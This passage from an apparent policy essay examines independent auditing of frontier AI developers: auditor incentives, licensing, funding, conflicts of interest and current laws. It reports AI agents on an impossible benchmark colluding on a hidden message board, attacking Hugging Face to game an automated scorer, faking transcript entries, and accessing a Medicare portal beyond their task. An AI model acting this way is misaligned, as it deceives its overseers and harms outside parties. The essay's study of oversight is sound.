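CAISI's record does not settle whether a government agency could do the job, since its reported stop-work order reflects political decisions more than the abilities of public servants. A well-funded agency with some protection from ministers or presidents might do much better. Hadfield and Freedman themselves accept that private governance cannot replace what only a government can do, so they are arguing for a division of labour. That seems sensible, since private specialists lack a government's power to compel a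 company to open its records.

### Keeping the technical finding apart from the political decision

Freedman wants different people to answer the mostly technical question of how likely a model is to help someone build a biological weapon and the political question of how much of that risk a country should accept. Scholl quotes him as saying that independent verification organisations could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes the same idea as a division between three bodies, one to build the model, one to test it and one to set the standard.

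The separation is meant to prevent officials from ordering a convenient test result and an unelected private verifier from deciding whether the public may use a product. The dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 shows why this might help. In June 2026, the federal government cited national security in ordering Anthropic to cut off access to the model days after its launch. Anthropic denied that the technique in question was dangerous, said that rival models could do the same thing, and complained that the government had shown almost none of its evidence. Hadfield argues that nobody neutral could settle the matter. A trusted verifier could at least have tested the rival models and reported whether Anthropic was right about them, leaving the government to decide what to do.

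Scholl calls the hope of insulating AI testing from politics "fanciful". Vaccines are safe, he writes, but that has not kept them out of politics, and Freedman offers no way to keep AI testing out. Scholl is surely right about how people would receive the findings, because a verdict that could cost a company billions of dollars, or seem to help China, would bring attacks on the auditor.

But keeping officials out of the laboratory can improve a finding even if it cannot make people believe it, so Scholl's example doesn't show that the separation is useless. Politicians and the public argue about vaccines even though scientists test them, but the tests would hardly be better if politicians ran them. Courts, insurers and foreign governments might also rely on a good finding while voters were still arguing about it.

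Freedman's version has a different weakness, because technical findings also depend on choices. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, depended heavily on how it scored cheating. Someone also has to define acceptable risk. Under the congressional bill that Hadfield supports, CAISI would do this with the White House science office, national security agencies and outside experts. An administration that wanted a favourable verdict could then set a lenient standard instead of pressuring the verifier. This would be harder to spot than a falsified test, because the government is supposed to set the standard.

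### A licence the government can take away

Without a licensing system, anyone can claim to be an AI auditor. Well-informed people may know that METR is competent, but if a law required audits, the existing groups could not meet the demand and new ones would enter the market. A licence would require them to show minimum levels of skill and independence before they could sell a certificate, and the threat of losing it would give them a reason to maintain their standards.

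The licensing authority would have to recognise a competent auditor, which is difficult in a field without settled methods. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found this gap in a framework OpenAI had proposed. The framework went into much more detail about overriding state laws than about the measurement methods, danger thresholds and assessing institutions that everything else depended on. An authority might therefore fall back on what it could easily check, such as qualifications and data security. Those matter, but they do not show that an auditor can tell whether a model is deceiving it.

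The government would also have to be willing to withdraw a licence. Scholl doubts it would be, because governments have avoided destroying large accountancy firms for fear of leaving too few. The accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, faced a fine of just $745,000. Scholl adds that government certification did not stop credit-rating agencies from approving bad loans before the 2008 crash.

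This reply is especially strong for frontier AI, because few organisations do this work and fewer still could handle a leading developer. If one auditor certified two of the largest developers, withdrawing its licence would leave both without a certificate, so the government might well look for an excuse not to withdraw it. Licensing could still keep out plainly incompetent auditors from the start. But withdrawing a licence will be a weak threat until there are enough good auditors to replace a bad one, and until then fines or bans on individuals may be more credible.

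### What METR found at OpenAI

The fullest public example of an outside examination came after the attack on Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August 2026. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models for their analysis, worth about $400,000 by their estimate.

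On 29 July the investigators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. These covered which models had taken part, what instructions the agents had received, what they had done and why, whether they had collaborated or concealed their actions, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The plan was for two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the evidence.

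The return visits gave the investigators much more evidence. They started with about 285 transcripts of what individual agents did and reasoned, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used, and had spoken to nine OpenAI researchers. To check how complete this evidence was, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

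The investigators could not run the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents, and they had to ask OpenAI for data instead of searching its systems themselves. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation requires being able to run every model involved and search the training data, neither of which the investigators could do.

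The attack began with a test called ExploitGym, which asks agents to break into software through a specified weakness. Its designers estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and many of those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but some discovered the others and set up the message board. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most agents that found the board while the attack was growing quickly joined in, even though their reasoning showed that they recognised it as unethical and outside their task.

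The investigators also changed the explanation of the attack. Earlier in August, Freedman and Hadfield had summarised OpenAI's disclosure as a break-in to obtain the test answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get false passes on impossible tasks. That is a worse problem for audit designers than stolen answers.

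At least 96 of the transcripts contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The fakes the investigators found were all small, obvious trials, but they could not rule out subtler ones. The agents' reasoning showed that they meant to deceive the scorer, not people. Auditors depend on such records, and these fakes are direct evidence that the system being audited can alter them.

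For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. It also allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, though the investigators say they disclosed any other removal that was important to their conclusions. They also say they worried that a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. This affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. A reader commenting on the report's LessWrong posting blamed OpenAI for the terms and called for the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board gets when it investigates plane crashes.

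OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, agrees that the unreleased model was mainly responsible. But the investigators did not see OpenAI's report in advance, and their terms excluded the company's safeguards and planned repairs. Readers therefore have an outside account of the agents' actions but must rely on OpenAI for how it plans to address them.

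The case strongly supports the argument that developers know things the public needs to know. It also gives some support to the argument from speed, because three specialists were inside OpenAI less than three weeks after the attack peaked, without any new law. But they were there by invitation, which an agency with legal powers would not have needed. The investigators also kept their findings separate from their opinions, roughly as Freedman would like. The report answers factual questions, while Cotra gave her personal view that the attack was "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Licensing played no part, and one investigation at one company is weak evidence of whether rivals could police a pact.

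The investigation also does not show that an audit would have prevented the attack. OpenAI has said that agents were using unsanctioned message boards during training from May, and by 26 June some had gained full control of an internal software store. An embedded evaluator watching the training might have noticed these signs and raised the alarm, but OpenAI's own staff were better placed to notice them and did not prevent the attack. An ordinary audit before release would probably have missed the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

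### The British tests and the Medicare delay

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute carried out 122 test runs and recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of them. This supports the case for outside testing, but it counts against the claim that only private specialists can do the work, because the institute is part of the British government.

Access matters partly because a clean result from a short test is weak evidence of good behaviour. Unsanctioned actions occurred in about 8% of the runs. If every run carries the same independent chance of one, the probability of seeing none in *n* runs is (112/122)ⁿ. An evaluator with time for only ten runs would have about a 43% chance of seeing none, and it would take about 35 runs to bring that down to 5%. The 8% rate comes from one set of tests, so it may not hold for ordinary use, and it does not measure how harmful the actions were.

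The Medicare case is about disclosure. OpenAI learned in August that its agents had accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and told the Australian government on 10 September, a delay of at least ten days and possibly nearly six weeks. OpenAI may have needed some of that time to establish what had happened. But the company alone decided when to tell the affected government, which is what Freedman and Hadfield object to.

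An auditor might not have shortened the wait. Wijk and colleagues were at OpenAI for four days in August, but their terms limited them to the Hugging Face attack and to events before 14 July. Even an auditor who had known about the Medicare access would have needed permission, or a legal duty, to tell Australia. A law requiring developers to report serious incidents within a few days would address the delay more directly, and an auditor could then check whether they had reported everything they should.

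## Who chooses, pays and can silence the auditor

A law that requires developers to report incidents works only if someone outside the company is willing to say when a report is missing. An auditor may hesitate to say so if the developer chose it, pays it and can edit what it publishes. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor asks "Is my business going to dry up?" before publishing an unfavourable report.

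### When leniency pays

A harsh report may cost an auditor its client. A lenient one may cost it a fine or a licence if somebody finds out. An auditor that cares only about money does better by being lenient when:

(chance of losing the client) × (years of fees lost) × (yearly fee) > (chance of being caught) × (penalty)

In an invented example, a developer pays its auditor $5 million a year and would stay for five more years, but there is a 50% chance that it will switch auditors after a harsh report. If the auditor writes a lenient report instead, there is a 5% chance that it will be exposed and fined $50 million. Leniency therefore saves the auditor an average of 0.5 × 5 × $5 million = $12.5 million in fees, against an average penalty of 0.05 × $50 million = $2.5 million. To make honesty more profitable, the government would have to raise the penalty above $250 million or the chance of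 exposure above 25%.

If someone other than the developer assigns the auditor at random and pays it a fixed fee whatever it finds, a harsh report no longer affects the auditor's income, and even a small expected penalty is enough to favour honesty. The developer could still offer a bribe, but in this example it would have to offer more than $2.5 million, and bribing an auditor is much riskier than choosing a friendlier one.

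| Arrangement (all figures invented) | Expected gain from leniency | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays the auditor | $12.5 million | $2.5 million |
| The same, but the auditor must leave after one more year | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| The same as the first, but with a 25% chance of being caught | $12.5 million | $12.5 million |
| Random assignment at a fixed fee | $0 | $2.5 million |

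The calculation ignores that many auditors will be honest at their own expense, and that those who aren't may never write anything false, because they can accept a doubtful explanation. It also treats each client separately, although a reputation for strictness could put off other developers and so make leniency more tempting. And it counts only fees, but developers can also withhold access to unreleased models. An auditor that needs this access may have a reason to be lenient even if it is a nonprofit that charges nothing.

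### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that these incentives matter in practice comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Highly polluting plants there had been required to submit a yearly audit since 1996, and the plants in the study chose and paid private firms to do it. The rules were strict on paper, barring an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row and letting the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, well below the estimated cost of taking the measurements properly, so some auditors had presumably not taken them.

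The researchers randomly put about half of 473 plants under a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits.
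- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but independent checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit, and many of these false readings fell just below it, where they would look plausible.

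The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose.

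The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show which of them produced the results. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy-based pay began, which suggests that this pay had a separate effect, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. For example, if a central fund pays auditors but plants still choose them, plants will keep looking for lenient ones. Rotation and the threat of losing certification were not enough to keep auditors honest, since the old system already had both.

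The full set of reforms would be hard to copy for frontier AI. An engineering college could check an auditor's readings by measuring the same chimney about ten days later, but nobody has an equally good way to check an auditor's opinion that a model is not deceptive. In the first year, 42 audit firms worked at the plants in the study, whereas only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier developer. The plants also had good reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of them in the previous year. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to other sectors. The experiment is strong evidence that auditors respond to who picks and pays them, but it doesn't show that random assignment alone would fix AI audits.

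### Credit raters and accountants

Rating a bundle of loans is closer to auditing an AI company than measuring smoke is, because it depends much more on judgement. Before the 2008 crash, banks packaged loans together and paid a credit-rating agency to grade them. According to Scholl, if an agency employee thought a package did not deserve the top grade, AAA, the bank would go to a more compliant competitor. A strict agency lost market share at once, while the penalties for leniency were perhaps a decade away and never large enough to threaten an agency's survival.

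Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite support this account. Strobl and Xia compared grades for the same companies from two rating agencies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The grades differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the team monitoring ratings judged more accurately than the more commercially minded team that issued them. The agency apparently had people who could see the problem, so hiring more experts would not have been enough to solve it.

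Losing its customers can hurt an auditor much more than a fine. Customers abandoned the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose books it had audited. The risk of ruin had not made Andersen careful enough, possibly because the partners who look after a client benefit from its fees now, while everyone in the firm suffers if the client later collapses.

The fine on FTX's accountants, $745,000, was at the other extreme. In the invented example above, a penalty of that size would be less than two months of fees, so leniency would be profitable even if the auditor were certain to be caught.

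Buyers sometimes push for stricter checks. Scholl points out that someone buying a building wants it to have met the fire code, even if the builder would rather have saved the money. He doubts that AI customers will be as demanding, because much of the harm from a dangerous model could fall on other people. Some customers might even prefer a developer with a minimal certificate because they believe it spends more time on features.

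Scholl also finds a weakness in Fathom's plan for licensed verifiers. A verifier's main sanction is to refuse the certificate, which means giving up the developer's fees. An earlier version of the idea, by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic, let a verifier impose meaningful penalties on a developer while keeping it as a client, which Fathom's plan does not.

Past reforms have mostly left clients paying their auditors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 placed the auditors of American public companies under an oversight body and restricted the other services they could sell to clients. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, testified in favour of requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress left that requirement out. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed auditors'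 incentives. Illinois has now written client-paid auditing into AI law. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must, from 2028, hire otherwise independent auditors to check their compliance.

### Who pays AI evaluators

METR takes no money from AI companies and is funded mainly by donations. Its supporters include The Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 METR announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, as CNBC reported. It still has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

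METR has also tightened its rules on donations. In an earlier post in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes said METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. She conceded that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR now refuses any donation made or directed by an employee of a frontier AI company.

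These rules deal with money but not with access. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 risk assessments, reviews and evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026. Companies co-operated with METR on 19 of them, and the other three examined open-weight Chinese models, DeepSeek's and Qwen. A developer that disliked METR's conclusions could seriously harm METR by withdrawing access, even if it had never paid METR.

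Apollo Research takes the opposite view and generally asks for a market-rate fee. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly paid and that the field should follow the model of established industries, at least until better mechanisms exist. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the result, and accepts no grants or investments from the organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company may not work on its evaluation. These sensible rules prevent the crudest forms of influence, but they don't remove the payment model's incentive to be lenient, because an auditor with a fixed fee can still lose future work over a harsh report.

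Investors are a third source of money. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how well models do industry-specific tasks, raised $40 million in August and grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year. Its investors presumably expect it to find many more paying customers, and AI developers are obvious candidates.

Donors can also have influence. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks progress in AI, received $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026, after about $3.3 million earlier in the year, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. A donor with no AI product to sell has no commercial reason to want a clean finding. But it may have strong opinions about AI, and an organisation that gets most of its budget from one donor could find it awkward to contradict that donor's views. This seems a milder conflict of interest than payment by the developer, though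 it could push an evaluator towards alarm instead of leniency.

### Personal ties

Critics of METR attack its staff's links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. They also point to closer ties with the companies. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation had ended. On that timeline, the investigator's spouse was not helping to govern OpenAI during the investigation, but the marriage would matter in any later investigation of the company. Curi also mentions an employee who had recently left Anthropic to work for METR.

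Other people have moved between AI companies and auditing organizations. Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI before he founded AVERI, the auditing institute behind the four assurance levels. MINT Research notes that AVERI endorsed the Illinois bill that requires audits.

The companies and some safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that former employees are well placed to judge a frontier model. They are right about the expertise, and a rule excluding everyone who had worked for a developer, or was close to someone who had, would leave very few auditors. But the same argument could excuse almost any connection. Disclosure and recusal are a reasonable compromise if someone other than the auditor can check them.

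At present the evaluators largely police themselves. METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Its staff also contributed to AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluators, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Readers cannot fully check how well the promise works, because METR keeps some information confidential. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even inside the organisation, which METR also applies to information about its funding and its relationships with AI companies. METR needs some such system for developers to trust it with their secrets.

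### The dismissals at OpenAI

An auditor also depends on employees willing to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak says he was the company's main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI said its own investigation found that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Wall Street Journal's sources said they were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went beyond this and that nobody had lost a job for raising safety concerns. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes all three statements in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The company later spoke of a "significant breach of trust". It has not published its evidence, and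 UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling* cites a TechCrunch report that OpenAI did not directly answer questions about which policies the three had broken.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies, and the researchers' joint letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material, according to The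 Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*.

Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI dismissed her over her access to an executive's email. She says she was given the access for recruitment work and had asked the IT department to remove it. By her account, she later accidentally opened a confidential message on her phone and told the executive soon afterwards.

Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this on the public evidence. A company is entitled to dismiss someone who hands over trade secrets, and it may have legal reasons not to explain the dismissal. But if Korbak's account is accurate, OpenAI did not tell even him what he had done wrong, so his former colleagues had little way of knowing what to avoid. The researchers say some procedures for working with auditors were still being drawn up, according to Do Rzeczy's *Polski badacz wyrzucony z OpenAI. W tle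 niebezpieczny incydent* (2026). An employee in that position might well decide to tell auditors as little as possible, even if OpenAI had a good reason for all three dismissals. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion with outside safety researchers. They also asked for clear rules on working with those outside researchers. OpenAI's research chief replied in a staff memo that the company "strongly agreed" with the recommendations.

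OpenAI has continued with outside evaluation since the dismissals, which Korbak feared it might use to abandon it. On 22 October METR published the vulnerabilities that it and Redwood had found in OpenAI's monitoring (METR, *Updates*), and in November OpenAI announced its pilots with four outside groups. But it is much easier to see whether a company has signed a contract than whether its staff are speaking freely. OpenAI also kept the right to choose which employees Apollo could interview, so Apollo may never meet those with the most to say.

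### Who decides what the public reads

Developers say evaluators should control their own conclusions. Amodei has argued that evaluators should publish their key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI has called for editorial independence, according to an opinion piece in Financial Express. That would improve on the terms of METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI could legally have censored.

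For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR adopted a compromise in which the four companies received private findings and could ask it to remove sensitive information before it wrote the public version. A week before the planned publication date, METR sent them a draft "explicitly as a notice rather than a request for approval". It made minor changes for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments. METR admits that it also left out, without marking each omission, several interesting details that supported its main claims. It judged that they did not affect its conclusions about risk.

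METR also gave the companies a "silent exit option", under which a company could withdraw and METR would treat it as though it had never taken part. METR says its need for good relations with companies influenced this decision. The offer made sense as a way to get four competitors into a voluntary pilot, but it limits what readers can infer from the result. If a fifth company had joined, had the worst findings and left, the public report would look the same, and the industry would appear safer than it was. There is no evidence that this happened, but the option is designed to keep any such exit hidden.

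The piece in *Financial Express* proposes that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide which dangerous details to withhold from public reports. The developer could correct mistakes and supply more evidence, but the evaluator's conclusion would stand. The public version would give the reasons for any cuts and note any serious disagreement. This divides power better than a company veto would, but it leaves open who appoints the reviewer, and a reviewer worried about being blamed for a leak might cut too much.

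### Possible remedies

One proposal is to charge frontier developers a levy and pay all the auditors from a common fund. The cost should not be an obstacle, because a thorough audit would take several million dollars a year and these companies raise tens of billions. But if developers still chose their auditors, the auditors would still have a reason to compete to please them. A levy also gives power to whoever runs the fund, and a government that disliked an auditor's findings could cut that auditor's share.

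Random assignment would take the choice away from developers, but Scholl objects that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to make private verifiers innovate. The Gujarat experiment suggests a partial answer, since auditors there could earn more by being accurate. But that required a trustworthy second measurement, which doesn't yet exist for many questions about AI. With only three or four qualified auditors, each would also soon be assigned to the same developer again and might want to stay on good terms. And a lottery couldn't treat auditors as interchangeable, because a group that studies deception may know little about biological weapons.

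Rotation is easier to introduce, and it limits how many years of fees an auditor can lose. In the invented example, an auditor with three years left would still gain on average from leniency, but one with a single year left would not. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting. Rotation also conflicts with embedded evaluation, whose value comes partly from giving evaluators time to learn how a company works. Replacing individual evaluators every year or two while keeping the same organisation might reduce personal loyalty, but the organisation would still want to keep the client.

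A guaranteed right to publish would end the developer's formal veto. But in a voluntary system, a developer can still respond to an embarrassing report by not inviting the auditor back. METR's admission about the silent exit option suggests that evaluators take this risk into account before anyone threatens them. The right would be more useful if the law also required developers to let in an auditor they had not chosen, though the auditor could still publish only what it managed to find out.

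That makes protecting employees important. A law or contract could let auditors choose whom they interview, allow interviews without a manager present, and forbid retaliation against staff who answer in good faith. OpenAI's case shows how hard the ban on retaliation would be to enforce, because a company can nearly always give another reason for a dismissal, and sometimes that reason will be true. Requiring the company to state its reason in writing would help with complaints like Korbak's, but a court or regulator would still have to see the confidential material to judge whether an employee had shared too much. The protection would also need limits, since an employee who gave away a model's parameters in the name of safety could make the danger worse.

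## How auditors would be licensed: the laws and proposals

Imposing random assignment, pooled fees and protected interviews requires legal power. Several proposals would create that power by licensing auditors, an idea that Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark set out as "regulatory markets".

### From regulatory markets to verification organisations

In a regulatory market, the government sets the outcome it wants and leaves private regulators to work out how to reach it. For driverless cars, the outcome might be a maximum rate of serious accidents. A private regulator gets a licence by showing that its methods would keep its clients below that rate. Every carmaker must hire a licensed regulator but can choose which one and switch later. The government checks the regulators' results and withdraws the licence of any that fall short. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to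 produce better and cheaper methods than a government department would devise. The threat of losing the licence is supposed to stop regulators from attracting clients by being lenient.

That threat depends on the government noticing bad results. Car accidents happen often enough for a government to measure their rate, but AI catastrophes should be very rare. Suppose a government would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe per developer per year. If every year carries the same independent chance, the government would need about 3,000 developer-years without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the true rate was no higher, because (1 − 0.001)ⁿ = 0.05 when *n* is about 3,000. With six developers, that would take 500 years. A licensing authority for frontier AI therefore has to judge a regulator by its methods, which are still unsettled, rather than by its results.

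Fathom's plan would license independent verification organisations (IVOs) but let developers choose whether to take part. Developers that do would get partial legal protection. If a certified model harmed someone, the court would presume that the developer took reasonable care, but the injured person could still win by proving otherwise.

This reward is awkward because the developer needs the protection most when the verifier has missed something, which is also when injured people most need to be able to sue. Supporters can reply that a voluntary scheme with no reward would attract only developers that were already careful.

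California's SB 813 began as a bill of this kind. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source, and LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes an early version under which certification might have protected developers in civil cases. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, a later version would have set up a commission to write a minimum standard for compliance with California law and an advanced standard for emerging best practice. Qualified auditors could have applied to become IVOs.

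Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The office of Sen. McNerney, the bill's author, describes a voluntary framework under the state's Government Operations Agency that takes effect on 1 January 2027. At the same time, Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. California will thus be able to tell the public which auditors meet its standards, but developers will not have to hire any of them.

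### What binds a developer today

As of the start of December 2026, no American law in force requires a frontier developer to let in an outside auditor. The European Union's rules go further but have large exceptions. The table compares the main schemes, with all sums in US dollars except the EU's.

| Scheme | Who is covered | Who picks and pays the checker | What the checker examines | What can follow a failure | Status |
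|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market | The developer, though the European Commission can appoint its own experts | Large-scale risks and the safeguards against them | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | The largest frontier developers | Nobody, since neither law requires an audit | Not applicable; developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | Capped fines | SB 53 in force; RAISE from 1 January 2027 |
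| California SB 813 | Developers that volunteer | The developer, if it takes part | Compliance with state law | Developers can stay out | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | The developer | Compliance | Capped fines | Enacted; audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | The developer | Whether the developer follows its own safety framework | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Bill |
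| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | The developer, from a list of licensed IVOs | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate | The same fines; referral to the Commerce Secretary if danger is imminent | Bill |
| American AI Security Act | Developers of covered foundation models | The government | Help with cyber attacks and with chemical, biological or radiological weapons | The developer generally has to act on recommendations before release | Bill |
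| Federal testing framework | Developers that volunteer | The government | Frontier models before trusted partners get them | No power to refuse a release | Voluntary |
| White House Accord | Six technology companies | The company | Internal controls | No legal penalty | Voluntary |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them and reduce the risk. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Act does not require an outside evaluator, but a code of practice published in July 2025 does. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act, though Meta refused.

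Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, and to give the EU's AI Office any reports they can share. But a signatory can skip the outside test if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a lot while evaluators are scarce.

Unlike American officials, the Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf and demand access for them, including to source code. The developer does not choose these experts or agree their terms. This investigative power is for cases where other information falls short or a serious risk needs examining, so most models may never face it. It still gives developers a reason to treat voluntary evaluators well, because they may otherwise face evaluators they did not choose.

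Ziosi and colleagues note that California's SB 53 was the model for the laws in New York and Illinois. Only Illinois added a mandatory third-party audit, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Ziosi and colleagues think California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, and its voluntary independent verification organizations (IVOs) could help by giving auditors practice before anyone is required to use them.

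The state penalties are small for companies of this size. IAPP's *A View from DC* compares state caps of $1 million to $3 million with an early federal draft that allowed $1 million per violation per day. The FRONTIER Act keeps the daily figure, so a 30-day violation could cost up to $30 million, ten times the highest state cap.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American scheme is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules and license the IVOs. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning, and its requirements increase with the size of the developer. Scott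 Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that it leaves start-ups alone and covers only the "handful of companies" building the most powerful models.

A large developer would have to publish a safety framework and hire a third party every year to check that it was following the framework. The developer and the auditor could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the findings. Because the revenue threshold is only $50 million over three years, the requirement would cover a heavily funded laboratory with modest sales, which Illinois's threshold of $500 million a year would exclude.

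Very large developers, which almost certainly include OpenAI and Anthropic, would also have to retain a licensed IVO. The yearly audit checks whether a developer follows its policy, while the IVO would judge whether the policy and safeguards are good enough. The IVO would report at least every six months and cover models the developer uses only internally. An IVO could therefore have examined the unreleased OpenAI model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

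#### How safe is safe enough?

Under the bill's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as help with a weapon, an autonomous cyber attack or a model evading control.

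This standard sets no upper limit on danger. For example, a hypothetical model with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage has an expected damage of $100 billion. If its expected benefits were $200 billion, it would pass a simple comparison of expected values. Many people would reject a 1% chance of a disaster that size whatever the benefits, especially if the benefits went mostly to others.

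The standard also requires an IVO to estimate the value of new medicines or faster economic growth and weigh it against possible deaths. That is a political question, and Andrew Freedman of Fathom wants to leave such questions to governments. The Under Secretary could issue rules that settle some of this in advance. Without them, two honest IVOs could reach different decisions about the same model even if they agreed about everything it can do.

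#### Who sees the findings

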